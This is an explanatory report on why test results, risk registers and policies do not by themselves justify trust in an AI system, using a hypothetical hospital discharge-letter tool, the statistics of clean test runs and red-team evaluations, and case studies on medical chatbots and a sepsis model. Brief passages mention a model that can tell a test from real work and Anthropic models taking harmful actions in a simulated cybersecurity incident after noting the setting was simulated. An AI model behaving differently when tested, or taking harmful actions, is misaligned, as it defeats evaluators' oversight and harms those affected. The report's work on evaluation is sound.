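# Why testing, risk registers and policy documents do not by themselves justify trust in an AI system

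## What justified trust in a system means

In engineering, assurance means grounds for justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. Builders and operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military equipment have had to supply such grounds for decades, and developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to borrow their methods. Organisations that use AI often base their trust in it on test results, a list of risks and a set of policies. These help, but they still need an argument that connects them to a particular claim about a particular use, because a system with the same test results and policies can be safe in one place and dangerous in another.

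The running example is an imaginary hospital that buys a tool to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The tool runs on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text, and a clinician signs every letter. The hospital's folder on the tool holds 520 test letters in which reviewers found no serious error, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. It also holds a register of 20 risks with a named owner for each, a policy on the use of AI, and a certificate from an auditor who examined a management system.

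Somebody, say the medical director, now has to decide whether the wards may use the tool. She wants to know whether it is safe enough for these wards, patients and clinicians, and she cannot tell that from the folder. The test letters show how the tool did on 520 occasions, but not whether the patients in them resembled the frail people on her geriatric ward who take fourteen medicines each, or whether a doctor at the end of a night shift would spot a mistake before signing. The register records what some people worried about, the policy records what staff ought to do, and the certificate covers how an organisation runs its affairs. Even if every page were accurate and the tool were excellent, she would still have to work out for herself whether the documents justify using it.

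The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) warns health services that good outcome figures can come from design or from luck, and that people who don't know which it was may have a false sense of safety.

### Claims, evidence and argument

The international engineering standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Robert Stroud of Adelard, a British safety consultancy, opened his talk *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026) with this definition. A note in the standard adds that assurance is always about a claim. A statement that a tool is assured is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the claim.

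A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The standard is fussier than that, and usefully so. It asks for a clearly defined property, and it lists the limits that a claim can place around that property. For the discharge letters they might come out like this:

| What a claim can fix | A version for the hospital |
|---|---|
| The property | How often a serious error reaches a patient through a discharge letter |
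| The limit on its value | Less than once in 10,000 letters |
| The uncertainty that people will accept about that limit | 95% confidence |
| How long the claim holds | One year, or until the supplier changes the model |
| The conditions | Adult medical wards, where a clinician who treated the patient reads and signs each draft |

Hardly any finding could contradict the claim that "the tool is safe and accurate", so hardly any finding could support it much either. The longer version also lets readers see a mismatch between the claim and the evidence. The claim is about errors that reach patients after a clinician has read the draft, but the test of 520 letters covered only the drafts.

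The standard defines evidence as "data referred to by an argument that validates the given claim". By this definition, the 520 letters are not yet evidence, because no argument in the folder refers to them. This section uses the looser, more common sense, in which evidence is something observed or recorded that bears on a claim, such as a test result, an incident record or a design analysis. Under either definition, somebody has to explain how the evidence bears on the claim.

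The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance on AI from Britain's data protection regulator, gives an example in which the claim is that a system is sufficiently robust. The argument is that its developers trained it on deliberately distorted inputs that imitate harsh real-world conditions, and the evidence is whatever shows that they did so. Stating the argument lets a reader object that the distortions look nothing like the conditions on site, an objection that might not occur to someone who had only the training records.

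The hospital's argument would have to include steps such as these: the test letters came from records like those of these wards, the hospital has installed the version that the reviewers tested, the reviewers would have recognised a serious error, and clinicians catch a known share of the remaining errors. The director may find that one of these steps is false, or that nobody knows whether it is true.

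The context of use is the task, users, surroundings, safeguards and consequences that the claim covers. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), on a digital replica of British airspace, treats context as the part of a case that limits the scope of the argument. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI that acts through physical machines, gives a longer list of what a top-level claim should identify, including the versions of the system and the model, the mix of tasks, the operating domain, who has authority over what, and the criteria for acceptable risk. Much of that list also applies to software that only writes letters. If the hospital moves the tool from adult wards to the children's ward, where doses depend on body weight, it is making a new claim even though the model is the same.

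An assurance case sets out a claim, its argument and its evidence for a stated context of use, so that others can check them. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, using notations designed for this. If the main claim is that a system is acceptably safe, they call the document a safety case. The standard's definition requires a "sound" argument, meaning one whose conclusion follows from its premises and whose premises are all true. Taken literally, this means that a document with one false premise is not an assurance case, and that nobody could tell whether a document was one until they had checked every premise. In practice, engineers use the term for the document they put forward for checking, whether or not its argument is sound, which is more convenient.

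Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe what happens when claims, evidence or the argument connecting them is missing. Claims without evidence give unfounded confidence. Evidence without claims comes from unfocused testing, which can satisfy a procedure without helping anyone to judge the system. They worried most about the third case, in which an organisation has claims and evidence but no sound argument between them, so it looks assured even though nobody has examined the inference. The hospital's folder is arguably worse, since it contains no claim specific enough to test.

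### A car inspection as a small model

Stroud illustrated the point with an everyday question, whether his car was roadworthy. He showed two certificates from its MOT, the yearly inspection that British law requires of most vehicles above a certain age. In April 2025 the car passed with no faults noted, and its certificate ran until 25 April 2026. On 14 April 2026, after another 5,696 miles and with that certificate still valid, the next inspector found a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp. The car passed again, and the inspector listed both faults as things to monitor and repair if necessary.

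The old MOT certificate was equally valid the day before the nail went in and the day after, and nobody knows which day that was. According to nidirect's *The MOT certificate*, on the Northern Ireland government's website, a certificate relates only to the testable items at the time of the test, and drivers should not treat it as evidence of the vehicle's condition at any other time or of its general mechanical condition. *How the new MOT defect categories will work* (2018), a post on Matters of Testing, the official blog for MOT testers, explains that a car must legally have a valid MOT and also be roadworthy, and that a driver may meet one of these duties while failing the other.

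A driver who wants to know whether a car is fit to drive today needs to reason roughly like this: the car passed its inspection three weeks ago, it has done 200 miles since, the tyres looked sound this morning, and the brakes feel the same as they did then. The certificate matters because few people can measure their own brakes at home, but it can't replace the other steps. The answer also depends on the journey, since a car that is fit for the school run may not be fit to tow a caravan over the Alps.

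### Where safety cases came from

The practice of writing down such arguments developed in British industry. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates its first adoption to the nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor site. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 required operators to obtain a licence, and the conditions of that licence impose the duty to write a safety case. According to guidance from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, licensees must now produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety and arrange for periodic reviews.

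Detailed rules governed most other workplaces. Parliament and ministers had added them over some two centuries, usually after something had gone wrong. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a history by an official in Australia's offshore safety section, gives an example from 1965. Nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Such a rule is easy to check, but it covers only the machines and dangers its drafters had in mind.

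In 1972 an inquiry under Lord Robens reported on health and safety at work, and the Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. The Act made those who create a risk responsible for controlling it, and its general approach was to set goals rather than prescribe solutions. Employers had to do what was "reasonably practicable", which allowed them to weigh the cost of a precaution against the size of the risk. Wilkinson points out that factory law had already used a goal of this kind since the early 1900s, when it told owners to fence dangerous machinery securely without saying which parts or how.

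Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, an article by a risk consultancy, notes that the 1974 Act does not itself require a safety case. The connection between the two is indirect. A factory can prove with an inspection log that it followed a rule, but if it must reach a goal instead, it has to explain why its chosen precautions reach it. That explanation, with its supporting evidence, is most of a safety case. Habli and colleagues give the usual reason for preferring goals, which is that developers and operators know best how to meet them, and detailed standards risk lagging behind the technology in fast-changing industries.

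Prescriptive rules have some merit. Wilkinson reports that many people credited the power press rules, and the inspectors who enforced them, with a dramatic fall in accidents, although he doubts that anyone did the research to separate the causes. He also thinks that a safety case system needs some prescription to work. Once the regulator accepts an operator's case, it is an offence for the operator to run the site in any other way.

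The method then spread to new industries in response to accidents. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough in England killed 28 people, and in 1976 an accident at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, led to a European directive. British regulations that followed in 1984 required manufacturers with major hazards to write a safety report covering their dangerous substances, their management and possible accidents. The method did not reach the offshore oil and gas industry until after 1988, when fire and explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men.

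Lord Cullen's 1990 public inquiry report endorsed safety cases for offshore installations. Barrell (1992), head of the government's new Offshore Safety Division, described the regulations then being prepared to put this into effect. Operators have since had to show that they have identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks to people to as low as is reasonably practicable. Stroud's slides trace the original concept of a safety case to Cullen's report, but that account fits the offshore industry better than the nuclear industry.

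According to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), Cullen wanted the safety case first to assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic about safety, and second to satisfy the regulator. Wilkinson's examples suggest why. The operator of a 1970s platform had added a pipeline from another field, and its staff realised only while preparing the safety case that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves. The changes cost about £6 million. Another operator, anticipating the regulations, built a separate structure for its crew's living quarters, linked to the main complex by a 70-metre bridge. It based the bridge's length on the predicted effects of a ruptured riser, a pipe that carries oil or gas up to the platform. These are a regulator's success stories and prove little about the average case, but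 the pipework is a fair example of what people can miss until they have to explain why a site is safe.

### What supporters of assurance cases hold

Supporters of assurance cases hold that tests, risk registers and policies are necessary but not sufficient to justify trust in a system. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, calls for risk registers, system documentation, safety evaluations and incident reports to go into one coherent structure that outsiders can verify. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use aircraft as an example. Planes are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. The fact that they do not crash in tests is only one part of the argument for their safety, but the argument would be much weaker without it.

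Some of these supporters have a commercial interest. Adelard publishes a manual on safety cases, and the engineering firm Synoptix wrote techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, which recommends an argument-based approach. Still, Synoptix draws a good distinction between being able to say "I know more" and "I know enough". After 520 clean letters, the hospital knows more about its tool, but it may not know enough.

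The logical part of the thesis does not depend on who profits from it. "No serious error in 520 test letters" does not imply "safe enough on the geriatric ward" without further premises, and a director who approves the tool on the strength of the folder accepts those premises whether or not she notices them. If they are written down, the ward pharmacist can say that one of them is wrong. The amount of writing should depend on the stakes. Under the international standard, the need for strong grounds depends on how heavily people rely on a system, and a tool that only suggests meeting times could reasonably go into service with far less than the hospital already has in the folder.

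It is less clear whether written arguments make systems safer in practice. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but they concede that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory approach. They also concede that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft found. Sujan and colleagues looked at six industries with healthcare in mind and suggested that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to lay out their risks, rather than to show regulators that their level of safety is acceptable.

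## What a clean test record can prove

The 520 test letters in the hospital's folder are a clean test record, meaning a set of tests in which nobody saw a failure of the kind they were looking for. The medical director can work out how much to conclude from them mostly by arithmetic, as long as two conditions hold. Each letter has to be an independent trial, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely, and the letters have to resemble those the wards will produce. Suppose for now that both conditions hold.

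### The limit after zero failures

Let p be the share of letters in which the tool makes a serious error. One letter is clean with probability 1 − p, and n letters are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tool erred in 1% of letters, the chance of 520 clean ones would be about half of one percent, so the director can more or less rule out that rate. If it erred in 0.1% of letters, the chance would be 59%, yet the tool would make around 50 serious errors a year in a hospital that sends 50,000 letters.

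To get an upper limit, statisticians choose a probability below which they will call a clean run too lucky to believe, usually 5%, and look for the error rate at which a clean run has exactly that probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. For 520 letters, the rule gives a limit of 0.58% and the exact equation gives 0.57%. The exact limit corresponds to about 287 serious errors in 50,000 letters.

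The 0.57% is an upper confidence limit, not a forecast, and the tool may make far fewer errors or none. The 95% means that if the true error rate were above 0.57%, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this tool's true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%. To assign such a probability, the director would also need a view, formed before the test, of how good the tool was.

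The hospital claimed that a serious error reaches a patient less than once in 10,000 letters. To support that from the drafts alone, at the same 5% standard, reviewers would need 29,956 clean letters, which would take about 5,000 hours to read at ten minutes each. If clinicians catch nine in ten of the errors, the drafts can contain ten times as many, and about 3,000 clean letters would be enough, but someone would then have to produce evidence that clinicians catch that many. Even a tool that erred half as often as the claim allows would have only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 letters without an error.

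### How far a clean run should shift the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean red-team result should change somebody's mind. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output and count how often they succeed. Kaur compares an "elevated risk" hypothesis, in which the model produces harmful output on a share p of the test prompts, with an "acceptable risk" hypothesis, in which it does so on half that share. The second rate is set at half because that is the improvement safety reports most often claim.

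A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a clean run of n prompts it is

ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the result favours acceptable risk. Multiplying a pre-test estimate of the odds of elevated risk by the ratio gives the odds after the test.

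If elevated risk means a harm rate of 1% and the alternative is half that rate, each clean prompt multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 0.99/0.995. The odds halve after 138 clean prompts, fall tenfold after 458, and reach about one fourteenth of their starting value after 520. At a harm rate of 0.1%, again compared with half that rate, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds only to 0.77 of their starting value. Someone who initially thought elevated risk was as likely as not would now put it at 44%. Part of the weakness is that it is hard to tell a rate from half that rate, but even compared with a model that never does harm, the ratio would be 0.59.

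Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean prompts that testers need in order to reach a chosen ratio, written τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)] ≈ −2 ln τ / p

The required number therefore grows in proportion as the harm gets rarer. Kaur works it out for four rates:

| Effect of a clean run on the odds of elevated risk | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
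| Cuts them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row matters depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A regulator who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should insist on the hundredfold cut.

If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, even a perfect result cannot halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because the rates are mostly unmeasured. Kaur concludes only that where a harm may be that rare, developers should rely on other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts).

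Still, the paper defends benchmarks against critics who call them nearly worthless, and its numbers for frequent harms support that defence. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests that also contains 520 prompts, is large enough for a tenfold shift at a harm rate of 1%. Kaur thinks this is a stronger claim than developers currently make for their clean results. Likewise, if the hospital director worries that the tool botches one letter in a hundred, the folder should do much to reassure her.

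Kaur adds that, with 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure whenever the harm rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000. This is less striking than it sounds, because a single failure can itself be evidence of acceptable risk. If the harm rate under elevated risk is 1%, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, compared with about two or three under acceptable risk, so a run with one failure still favours acceptable risk. The comparison also leaves out whether the model can produce a given harmful output at all. One reproducible example would prove that it can, but clean prompts cannot rule it out, however many are run.

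Testers can also get stronger evidence from skilled attacks than from counting ordinary prompts. Suppose that a skilled attacker would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attack would then cut the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. The rates in this example are invented, and to use the method testers would have to measure the attacker's success rate against a model they know is dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. When testers count attacks, a hundred messages from one expert, each adapted to the last reply, make up a single trial.

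### The billion-hour problem

Aircraft engineers faced the same arithmetic decades earlier, with a much harder target. Aviation rules in the United States and Europe require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type, which usually means one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not absurdly strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems.

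By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. On average, one copy on a test bench would take about 1.14 million years to show its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years.

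Fixing each bug that testing reveals and extrapolating the improvement does not get round this, because later improvements take much longer. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the record of a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed. Littlewood and Strigini looked at a command and control system between its 40th failure and its 130th. Total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to get fixed early, and those that remain rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, which will have had little testing.

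Systems that act rarely and run quickly can be tested much faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check a system that handles one input a month in 16 days. A letter-writing tool comes close to this, because it could draft thousands of letters overnight, but somebody would still have to judge them. Looking back after about 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubts had moved to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the test oracle, which decides if an output is right, was reliable. If the hospital's reviewers recognise only four in five serious errors, the upper limit rises from 287 letters a year to about 359.

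The same article rejects the idea that testing has a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which many readers had attributed to the two researchers. The limit depends on the system, the budget, and what else people know about the system. Aircraft do get certified, and their safety record is excellent. For design faults such as software bugs, western regulators ask manufacturers to show that they followed demanding development practices, not to demonstrate reliability statistically. Littlewood and Strigini had described this approach as adopting "some other, insufficient method" because nobody could prove the required figure, and they acknowledge that some people called this description a caricature.

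### Driving to safety

American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a self-driving car would have to be driven 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least that safe. As Strigini (2021) recounts, a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

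The calculation is still correct, but companies now run driverless taxis on public roads, and a fleet of 1,000 driving without pause would cover the distance in about 15 months. Because these miles come from service with passengers, people bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The software also changes along the way, and miles driven under an old version count towards the new one only if there is good reason to think the update made nothing worse.

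What a manufacturer knows about a car's safety before testing can also reduce the number of miles needed. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), the 275 million miles could fall to 69 million for a developer who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. That requires strong prior confidence, and 69 million miles without a death is still a lot of driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) likewise found that prior knowledge helps substantially when the design gives strong grounds to expect safety.

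### Conservative Bayesian inference

The best reply to the billion-hour problem is to require less proof from testing and make more use of what people already know about the system. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the case where nothing is known about a system except that it has run for n hours without failure. The chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is then about 50–50. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby (2018) applies this to an aircraft with 100,000 failure-free test hours. Its chance of completing another 100,000 without failure is about half, and its chance of completing a billion is negligible.

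Engineers usually know more than the test results, because they have reviewed the design, analysed the code and perhaps proved parts of it correct. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such prior knowledge with test results. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows that claiming ignorance by treating all failure rates as equally likely is less cautious than it seems. Such a prior gives a lot of weight to very unreliable systems, which a handful of clean tests rule out, so confidence rises sharply.

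Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for one number, the probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. For everything else the mathematics assumes the worst. After *a* demands (occasions on which the system has to act) without failure, the probability of getting through the next *b* is at least the smallest value, over all q, of

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵃ⁺ᵇ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵃ]

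where q is the failure rate that the system has if it is faulty. At either extreme a fault does little damage to the forecast. If q is high, the fault would already have shown itself, and if q is tiny, it will probably stay hidden in the next period too. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have escaped notice so far and common enough to appear soon.

Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a fleet of cars with a safety-critical system that has a 50% prior chance of being free of dangerous faults. The fleet drives for a year without a failure, and the manufacturer wants to know the chance of another clean year with the same number of cars. That chance is lowest if a faulty system would have had a 41% chance of a clean first year. In that case, the clean year raises the probability that the system is fault-free from 50% to 71%. There is still a 29% probability that the system is faulty,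 and a faulty system would have a 41% chance of another clean year, so the total is 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.41, or about 83%. With a prior of 90%, the result is 97%. These are guaranteed minimums if the prior is correct and the system is stable.

Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence an assessor needs to be 95% confident that a clean record will continue through the next period. If that period is a fifth as long as the record, 50% is enough. The assessor needs 82% if the period is as long as the record, 93% if it is ten times as long, and 95% if it is a hundred times as long. In that last case, the record adds almost nothing to the assessor's original opinion.

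This is why the claim has to concern a limited next period. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) use this limit to explain how aircraft certification can work. An aircraft type may make a hundred million flights or more in its lifetime, and flight tests might supply a thousand. But only a few aircraft enter service in the first six months, and the tests plus strong prior confidence may be enough for those. Six clean months then support the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. They presented this as a theory of what regulators implicitly do, and proposed experiments to test whether the numbers worked and whether certifiers found the account plausible.

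A clean record supports further operation for less time when the fleet is growing. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, a record supports five times as much further operation as it covers. Each clean year therefore supports five more years if the fleet stays the same size, but less than a year and a half if a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate. Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss the engineer Philip Koopman's objection that early users bear more risk than later ones. They agree, but think this is acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage.

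More recently, researchers have tried to reuse evidence after a system or its environment changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use safe driving before an update to argue for safety after it, on the assumption that the update was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a similar approach to a vehicle that moves to a new environment. In its example, 200 clean scenarios in the new environment raise confidence from 80% to 84%. If the new environment is very probably no more dangerous than the old one, another 1,000 clean scenarios from the old one raise confidence to about 90%, a useful but modest gain for that many tests.

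The weak point of the method is the prior. Somebody has to justify choosing 90% over 50%, and Strigini and Povyakalo admit that good data on how often particular development methods produce fault-free software are not widely available. Confidence in careful development has been badly wrong before. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose control system was certain to destroy it. A single failure also invalidates the argument, because a system that has failed is not fault-free. The researchers regard this as a strength, since engineers withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails.

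The difficulty is greater for machine learning. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could assign a meaningful probability to a complex machine-learning function having no faults. An assessor can claim instead that the failure rate is below some small value, but then failure-free operation, however long, cannot support a forecast better than that value without further evidence. Bishop and colleagues see more hope in simple safety monitors that watch a complex system and step in.

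Nobody at the hospital should believe that a language model will never make a serious error in a letter. But the pharmacist might reasonably be 82% confident that a short conventional program, which compares every dose in a draft with the prescribing record, has no dangerous fault. If the program then checked 520 letters without missing a wrong dose, she could be 95% confident that it would miss none in the next 520. At 50,000 letters a year, that assurance covers less than four days and only one kind of error, but the wards could start with that period and extend it as the record grew.

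### Trials that count for less than they seem

All these calculations assume independent trials, but the trials in real test sets often aren't independent. Testers tend to write prompts in families, from a template or by paraphrase, and a model that handles one member of a family well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. If the hospital's staff made their 520 letters from 52 patient records, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9 and the letters count as about 274 independent trials. The upper limit then rises to about 1.1%, or some 550 serious errors a year. This is an approximation, but more exact models also raise the limit.

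Published results can obscure how often a model gives bad responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, and about half of the responses to one of those four prompts were bad. Because users receive individual responses, they would want to know the share of bad ones among all 1,640, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

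Correlation between test results can also undermine conservative methods. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case an assessor who ignores even a slight correlation between failures can end up with dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor allows for dependence between tests and insists on the most pessimistic reading, a long enough failure-free run eventually lowers confidence that the failure rate is within the required limit. Roughly, this is because a very long run suggests that the system's successes come in streaks, and such a system can go a long time without failing even if its failure rate is just above the limit.

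Testers can correct for dependence, but no similar correction exists for letters from the wrong population, such as younger patients who take two medicines each, or for a model that can tell a test from real work. Kaur argues that if harm occurs only in cases that the test almost never includes but users bring all the time, the test can stay clean at practically any size while nearly every real case goes wrong.

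## When test conditions differ from conditions of use

Suppose the hospital's test had met every statistical requirement, with thousands of independent letters and reviewers who never missed an error. The medical director would then know how often the tool makes errors on letters like those in the test. Her decision about next month's letters on her own wards also depends on the premise that the test resembled the use in every respect that affects the result. This premise, the correspondence claim, needs its own evidence.

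Richard and colleagues make the same point about military systems. Testers examine one version of a system, under particular conditions, at chosen sample points and with chosen measures. Their results support a claim about the system in service only as far as each of these matches reality there. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use an imaginary medical trial to separate the steps from a result to a broader claim. In the trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Nobody disputes these numbers, but saying that other patients would also do better on the new treatment is an inference. Calling it superior also requires judging that three-year survival is the right thing to measure and that side effects and cost don't outweigh it.

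For the discharge letters, the correspondence claim covers at least these points:

| What must correspond | How the hospital's test and its wards could differ |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Staff picked complete records for the test, but some ward notes are half-finished when the patient leaves |
| People | Reviewers took ten minutes over each letter, and a doctor after a night shift takes one |
| Version and connected tools | The supplier has updated the model since the test, or the hospital has connected it to the live prescribing system |
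| Safeguards | The test had no clinician's signature, and the wards rely on one |
| Cost of an error | Reviewers counted every serious error as one, but a missed penicillin allergy can kill and a wrong vitamin dose usually won't |

Differences between test and use can also make a system look worse than it would be in use. When Anthropic assessed a set of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it noted that its commercial products have safeguards that would have added protection missing from those incidents. It also re-created one of the incidents as a simulation. Two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model had, though still at rates Anthropic found concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic was cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

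### People using chatbots for medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action, which ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions each scenario might involve. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a model, and people in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario directly, 60 times.

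| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

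People without a model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The first three rows of the table show where the models' knowledge was lost. Some was lost because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only some of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant added more later. More knowledge was lost at the end, when participants had seen a relevant condition on the screen but left it out of their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. The models were also erratic.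 Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted this. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than real people did, and their results varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. How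 often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

The models date from 2024, and today's are far stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether their users would do any better. More medical knowledge could hardly have helped with naming conditions, since the models alone already did that about 95% of the time. A model that is good at asking patients about what they left out might help a great deal. The study's own conditions also differed from real use, because participants read about symptoms instead of having them. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might panic.

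The hospital's users are clinicians, who know more than the public, but they may still use AI poorly. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse either way than the AI alone. The director therefore can't estimate the errors in signed letters by counting the errors in drafts and assuming that doctors will catch most of them.

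### A sepsis model and two definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to many American hospitals, released a model that repeatedly gave each inpatient a sepsis risk score, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

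*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

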